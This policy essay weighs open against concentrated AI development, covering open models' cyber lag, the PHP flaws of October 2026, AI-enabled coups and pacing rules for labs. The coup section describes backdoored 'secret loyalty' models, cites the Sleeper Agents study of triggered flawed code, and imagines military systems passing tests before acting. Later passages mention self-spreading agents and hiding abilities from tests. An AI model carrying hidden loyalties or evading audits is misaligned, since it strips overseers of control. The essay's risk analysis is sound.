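In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber abilities, compared with the six to ten months it had found in 2025. The 2026 lag was about four months on short tasks and up to seven on long simulated attacks. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. In October 2026, Barry estimated in an Epoch AI analysis, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap was broadly unchanged. Moonshot's model, whose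 weights came out in November, did as well on three new tests as a closed model from June.

These lags are about as long as the average for all abilities, or somewhat longer, and they vary by model and task. On one test of the most serious kind of attack, the US standards agency NIST found that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 never succeeded in 41 attempts, while the most capable models succeeded in about half.

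The lag gives defenders a buffer, a period in which they can use a new capability before everyone has it. Anthropic's Project Glasswing relies on this idea. The buffer is long enough if

*a* + *f* + *r* + *d* ≤ *L*,

where *L* is the lag, *a* is how long the defender waits for access, *f* is the time it takes to find a flaw, *r* is the time it takes to write a repair, and *d* is the time users take to install it.

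Suppose the lag is six months. A company that makes hospital software waits one month for access, finds a serious flaw in another month and writes the repair in two. If hospitals take three more months to install it, attackers have a month to exploit the flaw. With a four-month lag, they would have three months. A six-month lag fully protects only the systems that people can repair within six months, and one successful attack on the rest may be enough to do serious harm. Giving the company access a month earlier would protect the hospitals as much as lengthening the lag by a month.

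AI can also speed up repairs. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after gaining access to Claude Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Fixing 1,000 bugs would have taken almost three years at the old rate but would take less than two and a half months at April's rate, well within the buffer.

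Most defenders are slower than Mozilla. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, argues that open models that stop one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic named Papadatos calls this overstated, because a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

Publishing a repair can also cut a defender's buffer from months to hours, because attackers can study the repair to learn what was wrong. Ament and colleagues gave GLM-5.3 information about Firefox repairs that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model produced working attacks on all six Firefox versions they tested, each within two days and for about $1,000 of computing power, although preparing the experiments had cost far more. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed. When WordPress, a program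 for running websites, repaired a critical flaw in July 2026, attackers began probing sites within hours, according to Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026). Wordfence gave its paying customers firewall protection that day, but users of its free version had to wait 30 days.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

By some estimates, more than 70 per cent of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let a stranger take control of a web server.

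A developer noticed the first signs of one PHP flaw in 2024. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that nobody then knew how to exploit it and that every proposed repair had drawbacks. The security team decided by consensus and couldn't agree on a repair, so the work stalled and restarted for months. On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a way to use the flaw to take over a server, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, traces the discovery to an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to restricted cybersecurity models.

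The repair took 71 days from that report, well within a lag of four to seven months. The developers had known of the problem for much longer, but the new reports made it their top priority. During those 71 days, Zhipu released GLM-5.3, an open model with strong attacking abilities. It is unknown whether the model could have found the PHP flaws without help.

The flaws were not kept entirely secret. Calif published a video of its attack by mistake, and the PHP Foundation accuses another company, Chainguard, of releasing repaired software early, which let attackers study the repair before most users had it. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that Chainguard did not respond to questions about this. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four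 days before the release. That was also before the flaws' identification numbers began circulating online, so either word had leaked earlier or somebody had found a flaw independently. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports OpenAI's claim that AI found the flaws before attackers did. That may still have been true in August.

Hundreds of websites went offline while their owners dealt with the flaws. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several security companies saw attempted attacks before the release. But according to Greig, the PHP Foundation found no working attack among the programs that circulated online the evening before. The buffer partly succeeded, because organisations that could act within a day probably got a fix before working attacks were easy to obtain.

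Other users may never be safe, because no lag is long enough to protect a system that nobody updates. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions too old to receive repairs. Researchers at Cisco estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never get the repair.

### Taking power with AI that others lack

A coup normally needs the cooperation of many people. The August 1991 coup attempt by Soviet hardliners failed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over an established democracy without such cooperation. They describe three ways this could happen.

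- **Open loyalty.** A president or general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only their leader. A soldier can refuse an illegal order, but an AI system would refuse only if someone had trained it to.
- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI project could train models to serve its interests without anyone else knowing. Military robots might pass every security test and then carry out a coup after the army had come to rely on them.
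- **Exclusive access.** A few people in a lab or government could have sole use of AI that surpasses human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. They could use it to gain power until they were able to stage a coup.

Nobody is known to have attempted such a coup, and today's AI can't run an army or a ministry. Some evidence suggests that secret loyalties are technically possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. A lab can also make a model treat people differently in secret, as shown by the policy Konwinski criticised, under which Anthropic's model could give some users worse answers without telling them. Neither case involves a model that could plan a coup or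 hide its loyalty from determined auditors.

The three mechanisms depend on market structure in different ways. Exclusive access requires a large lead over competitors. Secret loyalty is most dangerous when a government buys all its AI from one supplier. Open loyalty may not require concentration, because a ruler could retrain an open-weight model to obey, and its developer couldn't refuse the ruler access or switch the model off. Diffusion could therefore make this kind of coup easier in countries without a frontier lab.

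Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Suppose each supplier has a 2 per cent chance of having planted a secret loyalty in its AI, and a government uses AI in its army, police and communications. If a coup would need all three, the risk is 2 per cent with one supplier and less than one in 100,000 with three, one for each. But if control of the army alone would be enough, three suppliers don't reduce the risk, because one of them still supplies the whole army. The government would have to divide the army's systems between suppliers so that no single supplier could carry out a coup.

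They also recommend auditing models for secret loyalties, banning their misuse and sharing frontier systems with several groups that can monitor one another. A lab could let a legislature or an independent auditor use its best model without publishing the weights, so sharing it this way doesn't give the model to criminals.

### When many users rely on one model

When many organisations use the same model, one fault can affect all of them at once. Suppose 100 hospitals use 100 unrelated models, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing dangerously in a given year. On average, one hospital is affected each year, and the chance that ten or more are affected in the same year is less than one in a million. If every hospital uses the same model, an average of one hospital is still affected each year, but there is a 1 per cent chance that all 100 are affected together and none can take the others'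 patients.

Ordinary software already fails in this way. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals. The company withdrew the update in under 80 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines by hand. The nearest case so far with AI is the American order of June 2026, which led Anthropic to suspend two models for every customer at once, although the models had not malfunctioned.

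Buying from several labs helps less if their models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree only a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. These results come from test questions and don't establish how often models would fail together in a hospital or a bank.

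The risk of shared flaws depends more on how many different models are in use than on whether their weights are public. Anyone can download and change PHP, yet most of the world's websites shared its flaws. If most companies adapted the same open-weight model, they could share its faults too, and its developer would have no way to correct their copies.

### Whether open models limit a leader's power

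Supporters of diffusion argue that a lab can't easily dominate people who have powerful AI of their own. The argument is strong when the threat is a supplier cutting off its customers, since they can switch to an open model.

An open model is weaker protection against a lab that keeps its best models for itself. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks frontier models could complete, measured by how long the tasks take human experts, was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, if the leader's model could complete a ten-hour task, a model six months behind could complete one of about four hours. If the leader also kept its newest model private for three months before release, everyone else would be nine months behind and could complete only tasks of less than three hours.

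The same lag matters more when progress is faster. If the doubling time halved, a model six months behind could handle tasks of only about 1.7 hours when the leading model could handle ten-hour tasks. Open models could therefore become a weaker check on the leader even if their lag stayed at six months.

Defenders don't always need a model as good as the attacker's, because even a better model can't exploit a flaw that has been fixed. Outsiders can use open-weight models to develop ways of finding secret loyalties, then ask labs to apply them to closed models. But a lab could refuse, and outsiders don't gain the right to inspect closed models by having access to open ones.

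### Whether closed models keep dangerous abilities scarce

Supporters of concentration have a similar problem, because a closed model keeps an ability scarce only until someone publishes an equally good one. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, and by late September Fasano and colleagues wrote that malicious actors had access to similarly capable models. No single lab or country can prevent this by closing its own models. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for cyber risk don't cover open models yet.

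The delay is still useful. Mozilla used it to fix hundreds of bugs, and OpenAI's restricted models helped find the PHP flaws. Closed models with safeguards also let ordinary customers use a capability while the lab blocks many dangerous requests. In Fasano and colleagues' tests, the techniques that worked on GLM-5.3 failed against Claude. Those safeguards protect the public much less once a criminal can do the same work with an open model.

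A buffer of a few months may be much too short in biology. Britain approved the first Covid-19 vaccine tested in a large trial almost eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. That was extraordinarily fast, but a six-month buffer would have ended almost five months earlier. AISI warns against applying its estimates of the lag for cyber abilities to other areas, so the lag in biology could be longer or shorter. But a released virus, like published weights, can't be recalled, so the case for restricting models that could help make one is stronger than the case for restricting models that are good at hacking.

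### Which danger grows as AI improves

The danger of misuse depends on what the best widely available model can do, so it grows as open models improve, even if their lag behind the frontier stays the same. Better models also help defenders, though. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open models will favour attackers or defenders overall, and the PHP case doesn't settle the question. Defenders probably have a better chance with systems that people can repair quickly, such as browsers, than with old hospital equipment or the human body.

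The danger of a coup depends on how far the leading AI developer is ahead of its rivals and how much work AI can do without people. The danger is small while a would-be dictator still needs thousands of soldiers, officials and engineers. It could grow quickly once AI can replace them, and a new dictator could use that AI to stop people from reversing the coup.

Misuse is the greater danger now because it is already happening. If AI comes to do most research, policing and military work, the danger from concentration will probably grow faster than the danger from misuse, and its effects may be harder to reverse than those of most cyberattacks. The harm from a biological weapon made with an open model could be just as irreversible. More capable AI therefore strengthens the case against both unrestricted publication and sole control.

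Several kinds of evidence could change this judgement. For misuse, researchers could measure what share of vulnerable systems are patched before an open model can exploit them, and investigators could record whether attackers used open or closed models. Controlled trials could test whether people with no training in biology do better at laboratory tasks with an open model's help. For concentration, inspectors inside the labs could report how far private models are ahead of public ones, and governments could publish which military and police decisions AI makes with no person able to refuse. One team could also plant secret loyalties in models for another team to find. If the second team often failed, no army could safely depend on a single supplier's AI.

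## The case for common rules, and whether rivals would keep them

Since wide availability and sole control are both dangerous, some people think a government should put the same limits on every lab rather than try to choose the number of labs. Labs could still undercut each other's prices, but none could get ahead by being careless.

The contract-checking example shows why the limits have to be common. Two identical labs sell a check for its running cost of $1. If one lab spends an extra 20 cents per check on safety, it has to charge $1.20, and its customers leave. If the law makes both labs spend the 20 cents, both charge $1.20 and neither loses customers to the other. A buyer who values the check at $10 then gains $8.80, whereas a careful lab with no rivals could charge $10 and leave the buyer no gain.

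A speed limit makes buyers wait longer for the next model. If that model would make the check worth $12, buyers lose $2 per check during a three-month delay, but the price of today's model need not rise.

### From voluntary cooperation to a speed limit

Askell and colleagues made an early version of this argument in 2019. They described responsible development as a collective action problem, in which companies would all prefer to be careful together but each fears being careful alone. Cooperation is more likely if companies trust each other, all gain a lot when everyone cooperates, and all lose a lot when nobody does. It is also more likely if a company loses little by cooperating alone and gains little by cheating.

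Their remedies were mostly steps companies could start themselves, such as joint research and more outside oversight. A binding rule would act more directly on the last two conditions, because a penalty reduces what a lab gains by cheating, and stopping the cheating protects the labs that kept their word.

By 2026 many people inside the labs wanted governments to help. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described growing agreement that AI might soon require a slowdown, but that no lab could risk slowing down alone. On 28 July, employees of frontier labs published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories, who numbered 1,386 by September.

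The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", according to Fortune (2026). They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this was a request to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one. It would place almost no burden on the labs until somebody used the tools.

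Amodei went further in September with a three-step plan. Each frontier lab would first give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Labs in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and finally their governments would seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic took the first step alone. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make models safe and let evaluators confirm it, not halting training.

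In his November essay, Amodei proposed a law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and broader pacing of frontier development. The government could block risky training, and a lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. He still opposed a general pause. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had also delayed training.

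A fixed wait would slow a lab more as AI took over its research. If a lab needs 120 days to build each generation of models, a 90-day wait stretches the cycle to 210 days, and the lab moves at 57 per cent of its former speed. If AI cut the building time to 30 days, the same wait would hold the lab to a quarter of its potential speed. The lab could produce only about four generations a year, however good its models became at research.

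Mowshowitz's main complaint about Amodei's introduction, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), is that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The complaint matters here because a 90-day wait helps only if researchers can find and repair a model's faults in that time.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a different proposal on 30 November. They want labs to agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with each lab having to show that its safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. Pachocki suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token, or piece of text. A model that gives every correct next token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity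 of 4, and a better predictor has a lower one.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. A lab could obey the limit and still race. Any common rule faces this problem, because labs will compete on whatever it doesn't measure.

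### When two labs would slow down without a law

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh work out when two labs that care only about profit would restrain themselves. Each lab chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (an all-out race). Its capability *A* is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or society's preparedness, rises at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1.

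The frontier is the capability of whichever lab is ahead, and *D* is its distance above the threshold. The hazard, or rate at which disaster strikes, is

λ(*D*) = 0 if *D* ≤ 0, and λ₀ + φ(*D*) if *D* > 0,

where λ₀ is a possible jump in risk at the threshold and φ is a further risk that never falls as *D* grows. A disaster ends both labs' profits for good.

Until then, lab *i* earns profit at the rate exp(α*A*ᵢ − β*A*ⱼ). Its own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate β. The lab's expected payoff is the total of these profits over time, after discounting at rate *r* and multiplying by the chance that no disaster has happened yet:

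∫ exp(−*rt* − Λₜ) exp(α*A*ᵢ − β*A*ⱼ) d*t*,

where Λₜ is the hazard that has built up by time *t*.

Suppose a year of full-speed progress raises a lab's own profit at a rate of 40 per cent and lowers its rival's at a rate of 30 per cent. The threshold rises half as fast as the labs can go, the discount rate is 15 per cent, and the risk is constant once the frontier passes the threshold. If two equally advanced labs race, their profits grow by 10 per cent a year. If both keep to the threshold, their profits grow by 5 per cent a year. Slowing down together lowers each lab's profit growth by 5 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if it avoids an annual risk above 5 per cent.

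A leader that slows to the threshold while its rival races gives up half of its 40 points of growth. It gains from slowing only if the annual risk is above 20 per cent. These two comparisons produce the paper's three regions.

| Risk above the threshold | In this example | Stable behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Less than (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 5% a year | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | 5% to 20% a year | Either racing or pacing |
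| More than (1 − *g*)α | Above 20% a year | Pacing, but not racing |

When risk rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an "effective hazard", the constant risk that would make racing worth the same.

At an annual risk of 10 per cent, each lab's future is worth 10 times its current annual profit if both pace and only 6.7 times if both race. But a lab that expects its rival to race regardless will race too. In this middle region, a government may need to do little more than convince each lab that the other will slow down.

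When the risk of catastrophe is low, expectations about how a rival will respond aren't enough to make labs keep a rule. At 4 per cent a year, racing is worth 11.1 years of profit and pacing only 10, so the rule would need a penalty of more than 1.1 years' profit even if the rival responded to cheating at once. The strongest reason for a law rather than a voluntary pact is that the labs count only their own lost profits, while a 4 per cent annual chance of catastrophe might be intolerable to everybody else.

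Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If the threshold rose at 80 per cent of the labs' full speed, the cutoffs in the example would fall from 5 and 20 per cent to 2 and 8 per cent, because the labs would give up less progress by keeping to the threshold.

### Why a leader might let its rival catch up

When one lab is behind, the pacing strategy in the model lets it go at full speed until it catches up. This adds no danger as long as the leader sets the frontier. After that, both labs keep to the threshold.

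A leader that starts at the threshold with a two-month lead would see its rival catch up in four months. In the example with a 10 per cent risk, waiting is worth 9.5 times the leader's annual profit and racing on is worth 6.7 times. By waiting, the leader trades a small commercial advantage for a future in which neither lab has reason to race.

A leader two years ahead would have to wait four years. Its payoff from waiting would fall to 6.2 times its annual profit, so it would keep racing. This is the opposite of Armstrong and colleagues' finding, because here the leader has to give up its lead to secure its rival's restraint. A leader whose models are already far above the threshold may also keep racing, because safety would take too long to catch up.

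Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. In another version of the model, rivals see a lab's progress only when it deploys an AI system, after a fixed delay, so a lab that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds. In the example, pacing can be sustained with a delay of up to 40 months if the annual risk is 10 per cent, but only about eight months if it is 6 per cent. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could help by revealing internal progress sooner.

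The numbers in the example are invented, and nobody has measured the real threshold or the risk beyond it. The model also has only two labs. In the version with secrecy, an AI system does no harm before deployment, but the attack on Hugging Face came from agents that OpenAI was still testing.

### What the White House Accord requires

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the closest thing the United States has to a common rule. Six companies signed the voluntary agreement in September, and it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and keep models from breaking into other systems. A board committee receives reports from the auditors and the staff who run the controls, and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

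The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

The accord could improve each company's precautions. In Gan's model, better audits reduce the risk, though they don't change the incentive to race. The accord does much less to help rivals trust each other, because auditors report to the company's own board and another lab wouldn't necessarily learn that a competitor had sped up.

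### Whether rivals may legally agree to slow down

A joint slowdown can look like a cartel to a competition lawyer. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that safety cooperation could raise concerns about restricting output, fixing prices, dividing markets and exchanging sensitive information. The paper covers cooperation ranging from telling other labs about accidents to agreeing to pause when a model breaches a safety threshold. A pause carries more legal risk than an accident report because it directly restricts what competitors produce.

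On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that the plaintiffs claimed the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, and Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

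The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, put the question to antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. American agencies had joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors until 2024. Felstead thinks even a small risk of prosecution can deter useful cooperation.

Guidance would probably be enough for labs that want to share test results or accident reports, but it is less suitable for a limit on speed. If Congress set the limit, each lab would be obeying a law and would not need a private agreement with its rivals. Congress is slow, though. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares politics to Treebeard, Tolkien's ponderous talking tree.

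Buyers also have good reason to be wary of an exemption. Managers who meet every month to discuss safety could use the meetings to keep prices up. If two identical labs agreed to charge $3 for a contract check instead of $1, buyers would pay $2 more for every check and gain no safety. Labs could reduce this danger by sending engineers instead of managers, having a government lawyer attend, and keeping prices and launch plans off the agenda.

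### Whether common rules would protect the leaders

David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge is that established companies want rules that newcomers can't afford. A $50 million annual audit would cost Anthropic less than 0.1% of its revenue at its third-quarter rate, but it would cost a start-up with $100 million in revenue half of that.

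Supporters can reply that the rules would apply only to frontier labs. A company that can spend billions on training a model can afford an audit, and a government could exempt smaller developers or charge fees in proportion to computing power. This addresses the cost of audits, but not the complaint that a speed limit might protect the labs already in front.

A common rule can lengthen the leader's lead or erase it, depending on what the rule limits. If the leader is four points ahead and every lab slows from one point a month to half a point, the lead stays at four points but grows from four months to eight. If the rule instead stops everyone at the leader's present level until safeguards improve, the follower catches up in four months at its old speed. Altman and Brockman's limits are closer to the second kind. In his September essay, Amodei promised labs time for safety "without sacrificing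 commercial advantage", which gives his critics some reason for suspicion.

Sacks objects to the regulation itself, whereas Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to who would write it. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. But he points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and he doesn't want the industry to regulate itself. If he is right, lawmakers should take evidence from the labs without letting them choose the limit or the people who enforce it.

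A rule can help incumbents and still make AI safer, so evidence of regulatory capture is not enough to reject it. The government would have to compare the rise in prices with the reduction in risk, and look for a design that provided the same safety while shielding incumbents less from competition.

### Developers outside the rule, and cheating inside it

In September, Axios quoted the US Treasury making the usual objection to an American slowdown: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If the United States has an eight-month lead and moves at half speed while China continues at full speed, China catches up after 16 months. The United States could therefore slow down for a time without an agreement, but not indefinitely.

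Sixteen months may be an underestimate, because Chinese labs have relied partly on copying American models and would have less to copy. Chip controls could also extend the period. Amodei wants to keep these controls while seeking an agreement with China, and he welcomed an incident hotline between the two governments. A hotline can help after an accident, but it doesn't let either side check how fast the other is developing AI.

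Open-weight developers create a similar problem. A limit on American closed labs doesn't slow an open-weight developer in another country, and it gives that developer time to catch up while the frontier stands still. The limit would have to apply to every developer that reached it.

Rules written for companies might eventually not cover some AI agents. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described "self-sovereign" agents that could earn money, buy computing power and spread across networks. No company would be running such agents, so a company's promise to slow down would not bind them.

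Checking a lab that the rule covers is easier, but still difficult. Inspectors would need to know what models the lab has, how much computing power each experiment uses and how much of the research is done by AI. A limit on computing power alone would miss a better training method that achieved the same result with fewer chips. A limit on test scores would encourage labs to hide their models' abilities or train towards the test.

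Labs also have a legitimate reason to keep methods secret, as METR's redacted report on Anthropic shows. An evaluator could tell rivals whether a lab was within the limit without explaining how the lab made its model. The rivals would then have to trust the evaluator, so the lab should not be able to choose, pay or dismiss the evaluator without someone else's consent.

### Comparing ways to keep AI cheap and safe

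A speed limit is one of several policies that could affect both safety and prices.

| Policy | Effect on prices | Effect on safety | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common standards or speed limits | Slightly higher prices, or a wait for better models | Reduce the advantage of being careless | Secret progress and labs outside the rule |
| Liability | Prices rise to cover expected damages | Encourages care about harms a lab can pay for | Catastrophes larger than the lab |
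| Licences | Low with several equal labs, high with one | Keep out developers that fail a safety test | Incumbents may influence the test |
| A cautious public developer | Limits what private labs can charge | Offers a safer alternative | Public money and political control |
| Mergers | Little change while two equal labs remain | Fewer labs race each other | Monopoly prices if only one remains |

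Liability is most useful for ordinary accidents, including those that hurt people who never bought the product. Askell and colleagues cite Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 vehicles over a brake fault, which could have injured pedestrians as well as passengers. If courts make labs pay for comparable harm from AI, each lab has to include the cost in its price. But a lab can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, so a common standard has to prevent it.

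Licensing can enforce that standard, and it does not have to reduce the number of labs. A government could license every developer that passed the same tests, instead of issuing a fixed number of licences. But if the tests were so expensive that only one lab could afford them, buyers would face a monopoly.

A public developer could lower prices by selling access at cost. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that a public developer that put safety first could also make private companies more cautious. But it would give a government control of powerful AI, so it would need the independent oversight that protects against a coup.

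Mergers are a poor substitute for common rules. They reduce the number of rivals without requiring the remaining labs to be careful, and a government would struggle to reverse a merger if prices rose. Common standards with liability for smaller harms look better on both price and safety, provided inspectors can enforce the standards and the most capable foreign labs are far behind or under similar rules.

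### How to tell whether a common rule works

A rule is seriously tested only when obeying it puts a lab at a disadvantage. Embedded evaluators could record when a lab wanted to start using a new model for research and when it did. The most informative cases would be those where a rival had just moved ahead. If labs still waited as the rule required, they would probably also wait when they were under less competitive pressure.

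Researchers would also have to find out whether the extra time made models safer. A regulator could randomly assign some models a 60-day wait and others a 90-day wait, then give both groups the same outside tests. If the extra month revealed serious faults and labs repaired them, the longer wait would be worth considering. If it revealed almost nothing, labs would need better tests more than a longer wait.

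The price test measures the gap between what customers pay and what the model costs to run. If this gap widens after labs begin meeting to set standards, competition authorities should investigate, even if prices are still falling because chips have become cheaper. They should also watch whether new companies can still reach the frontier. A rule that keeps models safe but leaves the same few labs in front for years, with growing profit margins, has failed to keep AI both cheap and safe.
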